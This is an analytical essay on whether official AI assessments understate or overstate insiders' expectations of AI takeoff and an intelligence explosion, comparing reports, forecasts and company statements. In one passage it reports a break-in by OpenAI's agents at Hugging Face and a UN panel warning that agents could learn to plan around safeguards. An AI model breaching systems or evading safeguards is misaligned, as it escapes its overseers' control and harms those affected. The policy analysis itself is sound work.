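# Do official AI assessments understate or overstate what insiders say about takeoff?

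## What is being compared: assessments, insiders and takeoff

Official AI assessments are reports on AI capabilities and risks that governments or international bodies write, commission or mandate. Their number has grown since November 2023, when Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Some now address whether AI could speed up its own development and how quickly it would then surpass human ability, a question computer scientists long treated as theoretical. Many people at AI companies openly expect something like this within a few years. Some critics say the assessments play down this prospect, while others say they give it far too much attention because officials repeat figures supplied by the companies and take advice from people whose jobs focus on its dangers.

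Part of the quarrel comes from loose vocabulary, and "takeoff" is the worst offender.

### Takeoff and the loop behind it

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts between a few months and a couple of years. People in the field use "timelines" for the separate question of when human-level AI will arrive. For example, someone can expect human-level AI in 2028 followed by a slow takeoff, or in 2045 followed by a fast one.

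Specialists measure takeoff in different ways and from different starting points. In the LessWrong forum's entry *AI Takeoff*, a "soft" takeoff lasts years or decades. Tom Davidson, in a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, chose an earlier starting point. He estimated the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he put this at about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined takeoff by economic growth. In *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, his slow takeoff is one in which world output doubles over some four-year stretch before it first doubles within a single year. World output currently takes decades to double, so even this slow takeoff would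 mean far faster growth than today's.

Davidson's forecast is therefore slow if one counts from the 20% mark but fast if one counts from human level, so an official who writes "gradual" and an engineer who says "fast" may expect the same timeline.

An intelligence explosion is one way a takeoff could be fast. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define it as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. In such an explosion, AI systems take over part of the work of AI research, and the added labor helps produce better AI systems. Those systems do a larger share of the work and do it faster, so the next improvement comes sooner. This feedback loop works more easily through software than through hardware, because a company can put an improved model to work on research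 almost at once, while better chips depend on factories that take years to build.

People take this seriously because the extra workforce could be so large. Chan and colleagues estimate its size by dividing the roughly ten trillion tokens (word fragments) that OpenAI's computers can generate in a day by the half a million tokens a model uses to do a human researcher's day of work. The result is 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million after allowing for error, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's systems do.

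Several things could slow a takeoff. Good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and a million researchers would duplicate a lot of one another's work. Experiments need computing power ("compute"), and if they need proportionally more of it as the largest models grow, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot set off an explosion. Whether they do need more is unsettled. Some tasks may be hard to automate. People who spoke to the newsletter The Attack Surface doubted that AI can simply learn to pick field-changing hypotheses, since there are no known correct answers to train on. Training a large model can also take three months or more, whether people or AI designed it.

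Chan and colleagues reduce the fight with diminishing returns to one number. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. They write the growth of A as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ measures how much extra labour helps and β how much harder each further improvement becomes. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because better software means more, or better, automated researchers on the same chips. The growth rate of A then varies with A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, so that the ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1, every improvement brings the next one closer. If r is below 1, progress fades.

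Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates the paper uses, put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research. Using average values and a starting pace of one doubling of training efficiency every 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues calculate that the second doubling takes about 3.4 months, the third takes 2.6, and progress reaches ten times its present speed after about 17 months. But the inputs are shaky. In two of the three fields, the 90% interval for r reaches below 1. The data also come from years when companies were adding chips, which probably makes r look higher than it would with a fixed stock. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which has the opposite effect.

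"Better AI" can also mean two things, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is the research it delivers per unit of compute. In the paper's model, gains in capability alone do not sustain the loop, since they only spread the same chips over more tasks. The automated workforce has to grow, which requires gains in efficiency. Anthropic reports that the share of its research work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. That figure mostly measures capability, so under this model it leaves open whether the loop could run by itself.

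### Four kinds of official assessment

Official documents differ in who holds the pen and in what the writers can see.

- A ministry can write the assessment itself. Britain's science ministry did so for the Bletchley summit with the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, which sets the risks beside drug discovery, cleaner transport and better public services.
- A ministry can pay a contractor. The US State Department hired Gladstone AI, a small company, whose action plan on advanced AI came out in March 2024. The department funded the plan without adopting its views.
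- Governments can mandate an independent panel. World leaders at Bletchley asked for what became the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February. More than 30 countries and international bodies nominated advisers, but the writers had full discretion over the text. They treat a dramatic acceleration as one of several plausible paths to 2030.
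- A government can run its own tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a research body inside the science ministry with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, examines leading models before their release.

The AI Security Institute's main public document so far is its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which includes results on simplified AI research tasks. It came out in December 2025 and draws on two years of tests of more than 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The institute also advises ministers directly. Its directors did so publicly in the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which counts as an assessment as much as a long report does.

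Speeches do not count as assessments, even when they draw on one. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham bases his warning that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement on his talks with the institute and the heads of AI companies. Unlike the letter, which is evidence of what the institute's directors believe, the speech is evidence of what a prime minister took from the letter and from his phone calls.

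### Who counts as an insider

An insider is someone at an AI company with direct knowledge of unreleased systems. Chief executives and chief scientists have that knowledge, set research plans and have to raise money. Governments hear from them often. The British institute goes back to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace surprising "even to them", according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

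Technical staff build and run the systems. They see the failed experiments as well as the demonstrations, and fewer of them have to talk to investors. But their pay often includes shares, so they are not neutral witnesses. Staff and leaders also sometimes make statements together. In July 2026, employees of several AI companies joined the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence in signing a statement, which Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, printed in full. The signatories wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and that the resulting speed-up is hard to predict. A joint statement doesn't show that staff independently agree with their leaders. Unprompted or private statements from staff would be better evidence of that.

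Outside safety researchers are not insiders, though journalists often group the two because they know the same people and share much of the same vocabulary. Many outside researchers have never worked with an unreleased model. Chan and colleagues point out that much of the data that would show an intelligence explosion coming exists only inside the companies, and that current reporting rules either cover internal use poorly or do not specify what to report. An outside researcher who predicts a fast takeoff is therefore usually arguing from public evidence. The argument may be excellent, but it cannot corroborate what a chief executive claims to have seen.

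People also move between these groups and collaborate across them. Jade Leung led a governance team at OpenAI, then advised the prime minister, and is now vice-chair of the AI Security Institute. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-wrote the Chan paper with Clark and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. The relevant fact about any given forecast is what information the person had access to when making it.

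### The two accusations

Critics who think the official documents are too timid can argue that the best evidence is inside a handful of companies, where the people who can see it say they may be close to automating their own work. Officials, meanwhile, pride themselves on a cautious standard of proof. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan praised the newly released Trends Report for putting "evidence, not speculation" first. On this view, that standard is sensible for most subjects, but an event that has never happened leaves little such evidence. Official documents therefore keep treating an intelligence explosion as one scenario among several, however likely it has become, and governments prepare for the wrong one.

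If this is right, AI should keep progressing faster than official assessments predict, and each new edition should revise its forecasts towards faster progress. People with more access should expect more acceleration than equally informed people without it, and staff should say in private roughly what their leaders say in public. Most importantly, the assessments' forecasts should look too low even given the evidence their writers had at the time.

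The opposite charge is that official assessments exaggerate the prospect of takeoff, partly because company leaders gain when investors believe that their product is about to remake the world. Darren Jones, a former British minister who himself wants a treaty on superintelligence, noted in a letter that some people put the whole debate down to "marketing hype" ahead of stock-market listings, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Officials can seldom audit what the companies tell them. Inc. Russia reports that much of the data behind the institute's November letter came from the developers' own internal estimates, which the institute acknowledged. Many advisers from the safety community also thought a fast takeoff plausible long before there was much to measure. The result, on this argument, is a speculative scenario published with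 government authority.

If this account is right, insider forecasts that give dates should fail more often than they come true, and officials who relied on them should have to weaken their claims. The passages on acceleration should be traceable to company figures or to a small circle of like-minded authors, and assessors without those ties should describe the same evidence more cautiously. Independent measurements should be lower than the companies' own figures.

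Both camps cite the finding that forecasts in an official document are lower than those of company leaders. The first camp calls this an understatement and the second calls it a partial correction. A lower forecast is an error only if the insiders are right. Superforecasters are a useful comparison because they are generalists, usually not AI specialists, with a strong measured record of prediction and neither an AI company to promote nor a ministry to protect. They also lack inside access, so their disagreement with insiders does not settle anything until the outcomes are known.

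### Late, or underweighted

An assessment is late if it was true when written but out of date when read. It underweights a scenario if it gives that scenario less probability, or less space, than the evidence available at the time supported. A reader who feels misled cannot easily tell whether the assessment was late or underweighted a scenario.

Time horizons show the difference between outdated figures and a choice of emphasis. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, popularized the measure. Using a set of 170 software and research tasks, Bengio and colleagues give the best systems of 2025 a horizon of two and a half hours at 50% success and 20 to 30 minutes at 80%. Their opening list of developments says that AI agents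 can "reliably" do some tasks of about half an hour, while the longer figure appears in a technical supplement. Neither figure is out of date, so the choice of which to put first is a matter of emphasis. There is a case for their choice, since models with a 50% horizon of two and a half hours succeed less than a quarter of the time on four-hour tasks. Still, a minister who read only the first pages would come away with a horizon one-fifth as long as the one in the supplement.

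The institute's work on cyber tasks shows how an assessment can become outdated. It found that the length of task AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that by February 2026, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and that the strongest models since then have improved faster still. If eight months was a fair estimate for the models then available, nobody underweighted the evidence.

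Other cases are harder to classify. Bengio and colleagues put the doubling time of the general time horizon at roughly seven months. Chan and colleagues, writing seven months later, read METR's data as showing a doubling about every three months since 2024. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by about 11 and the faster one by 256. Whether the slower estimate was out of date or gave too little weight to available evidence depends on what was public at the evidence cut-off for Bengio and colleagues' report, the date after which it included no new findings.

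Publishing assessments more often would fix lateness but not bad judgement. An old report understates AI while progress is speeding up, and would overstate its momentum after a slowdown. Secrecy makes lateness and bad judgement harder to tell apart, because assessors cannot weigh evidence they haven't been shown. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, according to Inc. Russia's report on the November letter, and some of those models may never reach the public. An assessment can therefore be out of date on the day it appears, even if the assessors correctly weighed all the evidence they had.

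## Side by side: what reports, company leaders, forecasters and officials say

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress will slow or stop by 2030, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically. They see "little expert consensus" on which path is most likely, and they do not rank them.

### The official range

Bengio and colleagues start their case for continued progress with the inputs. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and developers have needed two to six times less of it each year to reach the same performance. Bengio and colleagues think chips and energy could support this growth in compute until about 2030. They put the increase by then at 125-fold in the summary box at the head of the chapter, but at roughly 3,000-fold in the body. The two figures look like fivefold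 annual growth over three years and over five, since five cubed is 125 and five to the fifth power is 3,125. As with time horizons, someone who reads only the summary gets the lower number.

Money could run out before chips or energy do. One frontier training run costs about $500 million in compute, and the next generation may cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. If the models do not earn enough to justify that spending, companies may cut it sharply, and progress would then depend mostly on better algorithms.

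The evidence on automated research is thin and mixed. On a benchmark of AI research engineering, AI agents do better than humans on two-hour tasks and worse on eight-hour ones. Real research also has vaguer goals than a benchmark, and researchers can wait a long time to learn whether an idea worked. Even so, Bengio and colleagues write that if every advance that speeds up research also helps produce the next one, "decades of progress could happen in years". That is about the compression that defines an intelligence explosion. The official text therefore includes the idea, but it can be criticized for placing it in the last sentence of a passage on automated research, under a heading about bottlenecks that might slow progress.

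Bengio and colleagues say they go no further because there is "minimal empirical understanding" of the feedback loop in which AI automates its own development, including how much human oversight it would need and whether slow, large experiments would hold it back. They warn policymakers against both underestimating fast-emerging abilities and overreacting to technical advances that may have little practical use.

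### Four scenarios without odds

The chapter's most concrete material comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, which worked with the writers on four scenarios for 2030.

- Progress stalls. AI quickly does many tasks that take people hours, but it still makes things up and needs a lot of human help. The historical comparison is the speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off around 1960.
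- Progress slows. AI is a useful assistant that can handle longer jobs on a computer, but it cannot robustly learn new skills. The comparison is antibiotics, where the easy discoveries ran out after the 1960s.
- Progress continues. AI is like an expert collaborator that can do many professional tasks that take a person a month, with people giving high-level directions. The comparison is Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips.
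- Progress accelerates. AI is like a human remote worker, matching or surpassing people in cognitive tasks, though robots still mostly lag behind them. The comparison is DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020.

The OECD gives no probabilities for its four scenarios. Nothing in the text suggests that they are equally likely, though their similar length can give that impression.

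The fourth scenario is also less dramatic than its name suggests. It describes a world of human-level remote workers in 2030, which is where takeoff begins. It mostly forecasts when AI will reach human level and covers little of the months or years after that. AI coding assistants are one of several causes of this progress, along with continued scaling and new algorithms. The DNA comparison doesn't help much either. Sequencing sped up because people invented new methods, so it shows that progress can outrun an exponential trend but not what happens when a technology improves itself.

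Much also depends on what rate "continues" refers to. Bengio and colleagues assume that time horizons keep doubling every seven months. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, cites a doubling time of four to seven months for certain software tasks. Over four years, the half-hour horizon at 80% success would grow to about 58 hours, or a week and a half of work, if it doubled every seven months, and to 2,048 hours, or about a working year, if it doubled every four. The slower rate falls short of the month-long tasks in the OECD's third scenario, and the faster one goes well past them.

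The calculation is crude, because benchmark tasks are tidier than real work and Bengio and colleagues doubt that 80% reliability is enough for many professional uses. But it means that two officials could both say they expect current trends to continue and have quite different futures in mind.

### Whose estimate rose to 18%

Bengio and colleagues give probabilities for acceleration in one place, where they cite a pilot study that asked whether six years of AI progress, 2018 to 2024, could be compressed into two. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. Bengio and colleagues then write that "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%" in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, but they don't specify which forecasters. A reader could take this to mean that both groups moved to 18%, and so that the AI experts lowered their estimate in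 scenarios where AI was better at research.

In a study METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters raised their estimate from 8% to 18% under that condition, while AI experts went from 20% to 20.5%. This brought the superforecasters close to the experts' original estimate.

The experts' forecasts did not move, possibly because they already expected AI to reach that level, or because they thought an AI that is good at month-long projects would still leave other bottlenecks in place. Their forecasts did move when they imagined a panel of experts agreeing that AI could replace human researchers. They then thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Bengio and colleagues report the first condition, on which the two groups converged, but omit the second, on which they split and which is closer to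 what company leaders say they expect.

The definition of the event matters too. METR asked how likely it was that, in some two-year period before 2029, "effective compute" would grow at least as much as it did from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute accounts for both larger training runs and better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold.

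This is a demanding test. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute grows about fivefold a year, and they cite an estimate of about threefold a year for algorithmic efficiency, for a combined 15-fold increase a year. Six years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 15^6, or about 11 million. To fit that into two years, effective compute would have to grow about 3,400-fold a year. Both groups in the pilot thought a large acceleration in physical compute unlikely. If hardware kept growing fivefold a year, software would have to improve about 675-fold a year instead of threefold, nearly six times its usual pace on a logarithmic scale. The multiple would be somewhat smaller if improvements made after a model's initial training were also counted. Even so, if AI doubled the speed of its own development, which most people would find startling, that would have counted as a "no".

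The deadline was also tight, since a two-year period that ends before 2029 must start by January 2027. If AI began to transform AI research in mid-2028, the question would almost certainly have resolved "no", however fast progress then became. Bengio and colleagues cite the result in a chapter about 2030, so the 8% and 20% are better read as minimum figures for acceleration by the end of the decade.

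These numbers are all weak evidence. The study had only eight AI experts and ten superforecasters. METR selected the experts for technical research experience in AI or experience in forecasting its progress, and says they are not representative of AI specialists. On several questions the participants differed by several orders of magnitude, so a median of eight or ten answers depends heavily on who took part. METR calls the results "suggestive evidence". They came out in August 2025, before any of the 2026 models.

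The most striking disagreement in the study was about what would follow an acceleration. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of Covid-19. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% for each event, and the experts' was above 18%. A gap remained even when both groups supposed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can do most of what people can do), had arrived. The superforecasters were split on that and expected physical limits and human intervention to hold back the effects. Some of the apparent dispute about the speed of takeoff may therefore be about how much a fast takeoff would change outside the laboratory.

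### People with inside knowledge

Company leaders usually talk about superintelligence, which is a different event, and seldom attach a probability to it. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on social media that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that what humanity does over the next year will have great consequences. According to Common Dreams, he said that forthcoming models could automate AI research, improve themselves beyond human abilities and dramatically speed up work in biology, weapons and economics. He also said people could lose control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are in every field.

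This is a strong statement from someone in a position to know, but it's hard to test. Wang gave no date or odds and said only what "could" happen. Common Dreams presents the post as a reaction to news from a competitor. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had said he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with help from the company's Claude model, but nobody had yet verified the claim. Wang may also have been drawing on what he had seen at Meta, but the quoted passages don't show it. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, objected that Wang never said that Meta would slow down or that the government should step in.

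Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, was more specific. In October 2026 he told a conference that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. That would be between October 2027 and April 2028. He also called AI's abilities "spiky" because he thinks models are already superintelligent in many ways at mathematics but can still lack common sense. He thinks the abilities to watch are persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity. Turner has left the company, so he has less to gain from its share price but also less access to its unreleased models.

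Current staff tend to talk about danger. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%. He was responding to the resignation of his colleague Jacob Coxon, who had accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives by pursuing superintelligence.

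Coxon's resignation is difficult to dismiss as marketing, but it shows what he thinks of the companies' goal, not when he expects them to reach it. Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years does imply something about timing, because he must give at least the same chance to AI becoming powerful enough to do it by then. He could still think that superintelligence will most likely take more than a decade.

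Insiders also hedge more when they write together. July's joint statement by company staff and leaders did not forecast the speed-up, and the September paper that Clark and Pachocki co-wrote leaves open whether software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the former insider with the best-known forecast, had moved his dates later by the time Bengio and colleagues published. He left OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding in 2027 and becomes superintelligent later that year. At the end of December the group moved its forecast for superintelligence to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, and Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario.

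The revision changed the expected speed of takeoff as well as its date. The original forecast had AI going from automated coding to superintelligence within a year, while the new one puts automated coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, a gap of up to a few years. That is still fast by most standards, but it gives governments much longer to respond. The 2034 date may not be the group's current view. In September 2026, CBS News reported the group's range for superintelligence as one to ten years, which covers both Turner's forecast and the group's date from the previous December.

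Malcolm Murray, a chapter lead on the official report, also said that many other people had pushed their timelines back over the previous year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of an article in The Guardian. He expected the "enormous inertia" of the real world to delay any complete transformation of society. Murray was speaking for himself, but his remark suggests that the report was not unusual at the time in declining to favour acceleration, even among people who work on AI risk.

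### Other officials, and the people they advise

The UN panel's preliminary report, from July 2026, is more emphatic about the present than about takeoff. The panel writes that progress is accelerating in some areas and that, if task lengths keep doubling as they have, AI agents will soon do work that takes programmers days or weeks. It also acknowledges that AI development is "outpacing prior expert assessments". The executive summary lists AI development among AI's useful applications but includes no scenario in which this speeds up progress. The panel is much more direct about control, saying that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. It claims "broad consensus" among its forty members, who come from countries as different as the United States, China and Russia.

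The panel's next text, a brief submitted to the General Assembly in September, also concentrated on control. It was about the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a repository for AI models. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* quotes Bengio, the panel's co-chair, as saying that three conditions for losing control had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel also wrote that the problem was "not only a question of speed", because agents might learn to understand safeguards and plan around them. This is a fair point, since a slow takeoff with safeguards that don't work could be worse than a faster one with safeguards that do. But it doesn't help a government estimate how much time it has. The panel's next annual report is meant to inform a UN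 meeting in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

British officials have gone further. Burnham's warning about AI that develops with almost no human involvement is close to what Wang describes, and much more definite than anything in the report Britain helped produce in February.

Officials in Washington have leaned the other way. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks said the predictions of doom had been wrong. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI distracting, harmful and effectively disproved. *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, the Slovene edition of Lovely's MIT Technology Review article, quotes both men. Their remarks and Burnham's speech show that officials as a group don't lean towards either side.

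In a survey for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*) questioned more than 100 national security practitioners, the kind of people who would have to act on these assessments. A majority put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would personally accept. The practitioners would not prioritise developing general-purpose, highly autonomous systems, and they disagreed about whether anyone would notice a loss of control before it mattered.

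The survey's foreword criticizes the national conversation about AI as "breathless in industry, ponderous in government", which is a brief version of the charge that official assessments understate takeoff. But the project, which began in October 2025, had money and help from the Future of Life Institute, which runs a petition to halt the development of superintelligence. The think tank behind the survey says that its funders do not determine its conclusions. Two of the survey's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, the group behind the pilot study. The foreword also says the sample size was meant to keep the audience from being "overly biased in either direction", but a larger sample reduces only random error. Bias depends on who was invited and who accepted. The survey is decent evidence that practitioners are worried, but it isn't independent evidence of how fast AI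 will advance, because most of them will have formed their views from the same public sources as everyone else.

### The numbers together

| Who | Date | What they were forecasting | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR pilot, superforecasters | August 2025 | Six years of growth in effective compute within two, before 2029 | 8%, or 18% if AI outperforms humans on month-long research projects |
| METR pilot, AI forecasting experts | August 2025 | The same | 20%, or 20.5% on the same condition |
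| AI Futures Project, in The Independent | December 2025 | Superintelligence | 2034 |
| Bengio and colleagues | February 2026 | AI's abilities in 2030 | Four scenarios, from a stall to human-level remote workers, without probabilities |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | July 2026 | Length of software tasks | Days or weeks "soon", if the trend continues |
| Joint statement by company staff and leaders | July 2026 | Automated AI research | Leading companies "could be close" |
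| AI Futures Project, in CBS News | September 2026 | Superintelligence | One to ten years |
| Alex Turner, in NDTV | October 2026 | Superintelligence | Possibly a year to 18 months |
| Alexandr Wang, in Common Dreams | November 2026 | Superintelligence | "Arriving", without a date or probability |

Only the two rows from the METR pilot are answers to the same question. The rows on superintelligence come close, but the word's meaning varies. The Future of Life Institute's petition uses it for AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Turner applies it to a single field when he says that AI is already superintelligent at mathematics in many ways, and Wang imagines something a thousand times more capable than people. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 is predicting far more than the OECD's fourth scenario by the petition's standard, but may be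 predicting roughly the same thing by a looser one.

A company could be close to automating AI research without being close to a threefold acceleration, since experiments might still take just as long to run. The superforecasters seem to agree. Even supposing that AI was better than people at month-long research projects, they gave a threefold acceleration less than a one-in-five chance. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the difference between the official forecast and the insiders' as an understatement.

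Bengio and colleagues roughly agree with the participants in the METR pilot, who thought dramatic acceleration plausible but unlikely, although the official text describes it only as "plausible". If the OECD's four scenarios were read as equally likely, the fastest would have a 25% chance. That is more than either group gave for a threefold acceleration, though the two events are not the same. When the report came out, it was also compatible with the AI Futures Project's view. If AI automates coding in the early 2030s and becomes superintelligent in 2034, 2030 should fall somewhere between the third and fourth scenarios.

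The official text differs greatly from what Turner and Wang say. If Turner is right, AI will pass the endpoint of the OECD's fastest scenario about two years early and keep going, and none of the four scenarios describes what the world would look like by 2030. This is the strongest evidence here of understatement. But the statements came eight or nine months after the report, following a run of stronger models, so they cannot show that Bengio and colleagues misjudged the evidence available in February. The AI Futures Project, whose founder had strong reasons to stress urgency, was pushing its forecast dates further into the future that winter.

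## How drafting for agreement changes a report

Bengio and colleagues may have declined to rank their paths to 2030 because experts disagree, or because they settled on sentences that many reviewers could accept. The published text fits either explanation. To choose between them, it helps to know who had power over the wording and what some of the same people wrote seven months later in a paper that only its own authors had to approve.

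### Who comments and who decides

A team of 34, chaired by Bengio, wrote the *International AI Safety Report*. Outside specialists read early drafts on their own subjects. The team then sent a consolidated draft to advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, and to 24 senior advisers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The reviewers also included representatives of eighteen companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and of about thirty civil society groups. The team says it took up comments "where appropriate".

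No reviewer had a veto. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures*, written for the first edition, gives the Chair ultimate responsibility and the final decision, while the nominated panel advises. The United States declined to back the second edition, which was published anyway.

The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* was still written under softer pressure. Its panel's membership page lists Canada's chief science adviser and a professor from São Paulo, and panel members are expected to promote the findings in their own countries. Writers who want their help have a reason to avoid sentences that would embarrass members at home. The writers also disagreed among themselves but had to share one text. It carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, even though he had the final say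 on it.

The UK government said that the guiding principles drew on good practice at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for the UN. But the IPCC gives governments far more power, through a plenary meeting that has no equivalent for the AI report. After scientists write the long chapters, government delegates at this meeting go through the summary for policymakers line by line, and a sentence stays only if all the delegations can accept it.

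The AI report may not be a consensus document. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, called it the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy and argued that it should remain a synthesis. A synthesis includes pointing out where scientists already agree, but Bommasani wanted NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to take on the separate job of getting them to agree. He later joined the writing group for the report's second edition.

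Bommasani explains that IPCC authors reach agreement through repeated discussion, without voting. Where they can't agree, they can describe alternative interpretations, and they use a fixed vocabulary tied to probabilities, in which "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Governments have more power over an IPCC summary than over the AI report, yet readers of the IPCC summary usually learn more about the odds. Bengio's team could print a scenario that a government disliked, but the procedure didn't require them to say how likely it was.

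The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes a third design, based on voting. An advisory council would aim for consensus on the UN panel's reports but could approve them, or amend their language, by a two-thirds majority. Under these rules, one hostile government could not delete a scenario, but a large bloc could. The proposal also mentions notes of dissent, which an outvoted minority could use to say that it expected a fast takeoff.

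### Where a contested scenario loses weight

A scenario loses some force when writers present it as a matter of disagreement. Bengio and colleagues write that experts disagree about whether automated research could speed up progress dramatically, and that "some have hypothesised" that it would. "Some" could mean a tenth of the field or most of it. Their chapter on 2030 never uses the term "intelligence explosion". The executive summary's passage on the years to 2030 mentions the feedback loop in brackets, as an example of what might accelerate progress.

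Writers also do this when no government nominees review their work. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, introduces the same question as a split between observers. Some think they are seeing the start of the "intelligence explosion" that the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted in 1964. Others think AI tools in a laboratory are about as mundane as spreadsheets replacing paper. This is a normal way to introduce a live dispute, so the phrasing alone is poor evidence that reviewers watered anything down.

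The missing probability is a bit more suspicious because Bengio and colleagues do print forecasts on other subjects. They cite a Forecasting Research Institute study in which experts saw a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. The experts also expected AI to use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030. Bengio and colleagues calculate that, if the existing trend holds, AI will complete software tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. For acceleration, they give only the pilot study's figures and the word "plausible". A busy official is likely to remember the trend because it comes with dates.

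The official report's chapter on 2030 leaves out the following quantitative estimates, some of which members of the report's writing group helped produce. Chan and colleagues calculated a tenfold speed-up in their September paper, taking their main inputs from two 2025 studies that Anson Ho, a member of the group, co-wrote. They also based their count of millions of automated researchers on an October 2025 estimate that Ho co-wrote. Tom Davidson, another member, co-wrote a 2025 paper estimating whether automating AI research would cause a software intelligence explosion.

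The report does not reproduce reviewers' comments, so nobody outside the team can tell whether a reviewer objected to this work, whether the writers decided against it or whether it was ever in a draft. They could reasonably have left it out because the estimates of r, the ratio behind that calculation, are shaky. Some of the work may also have appeared too close to the evidence cut-off, since the team used only what was published before December 2025. But IPCC authors can print a weak estimate and label it "low confidence". Bengio and colleagues say only that little is known about the loop, which is fair given the evidence but leaves readers unaware that anyone has tried to measure it.

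### The same people in September

Chan and colleagues published their paper on 28 September 2026. Eight of its 22 authors had a named role in the official report. Bengio chaired it and Hinton was a senior adviser. Davidson, Sam Manning and Girish Sastry were in the writing group. Sören Mindermann was scientific adviser to the Chair and is the last author listed on both documents. Chan and the economist Anton Korinek were informal reviewers. Clark and Pachocki had no named role, though their companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, were among the industry reviewers.

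| Subject | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Chan and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Could automated research cause a dramatic acceleration? | Plausible; experts disagree | Preliminary evidence suggests that it could |
| Length of tasks AI completes, if trends hold | Several days by 2030, in software engineering | Months by mid-2028, in AI research |
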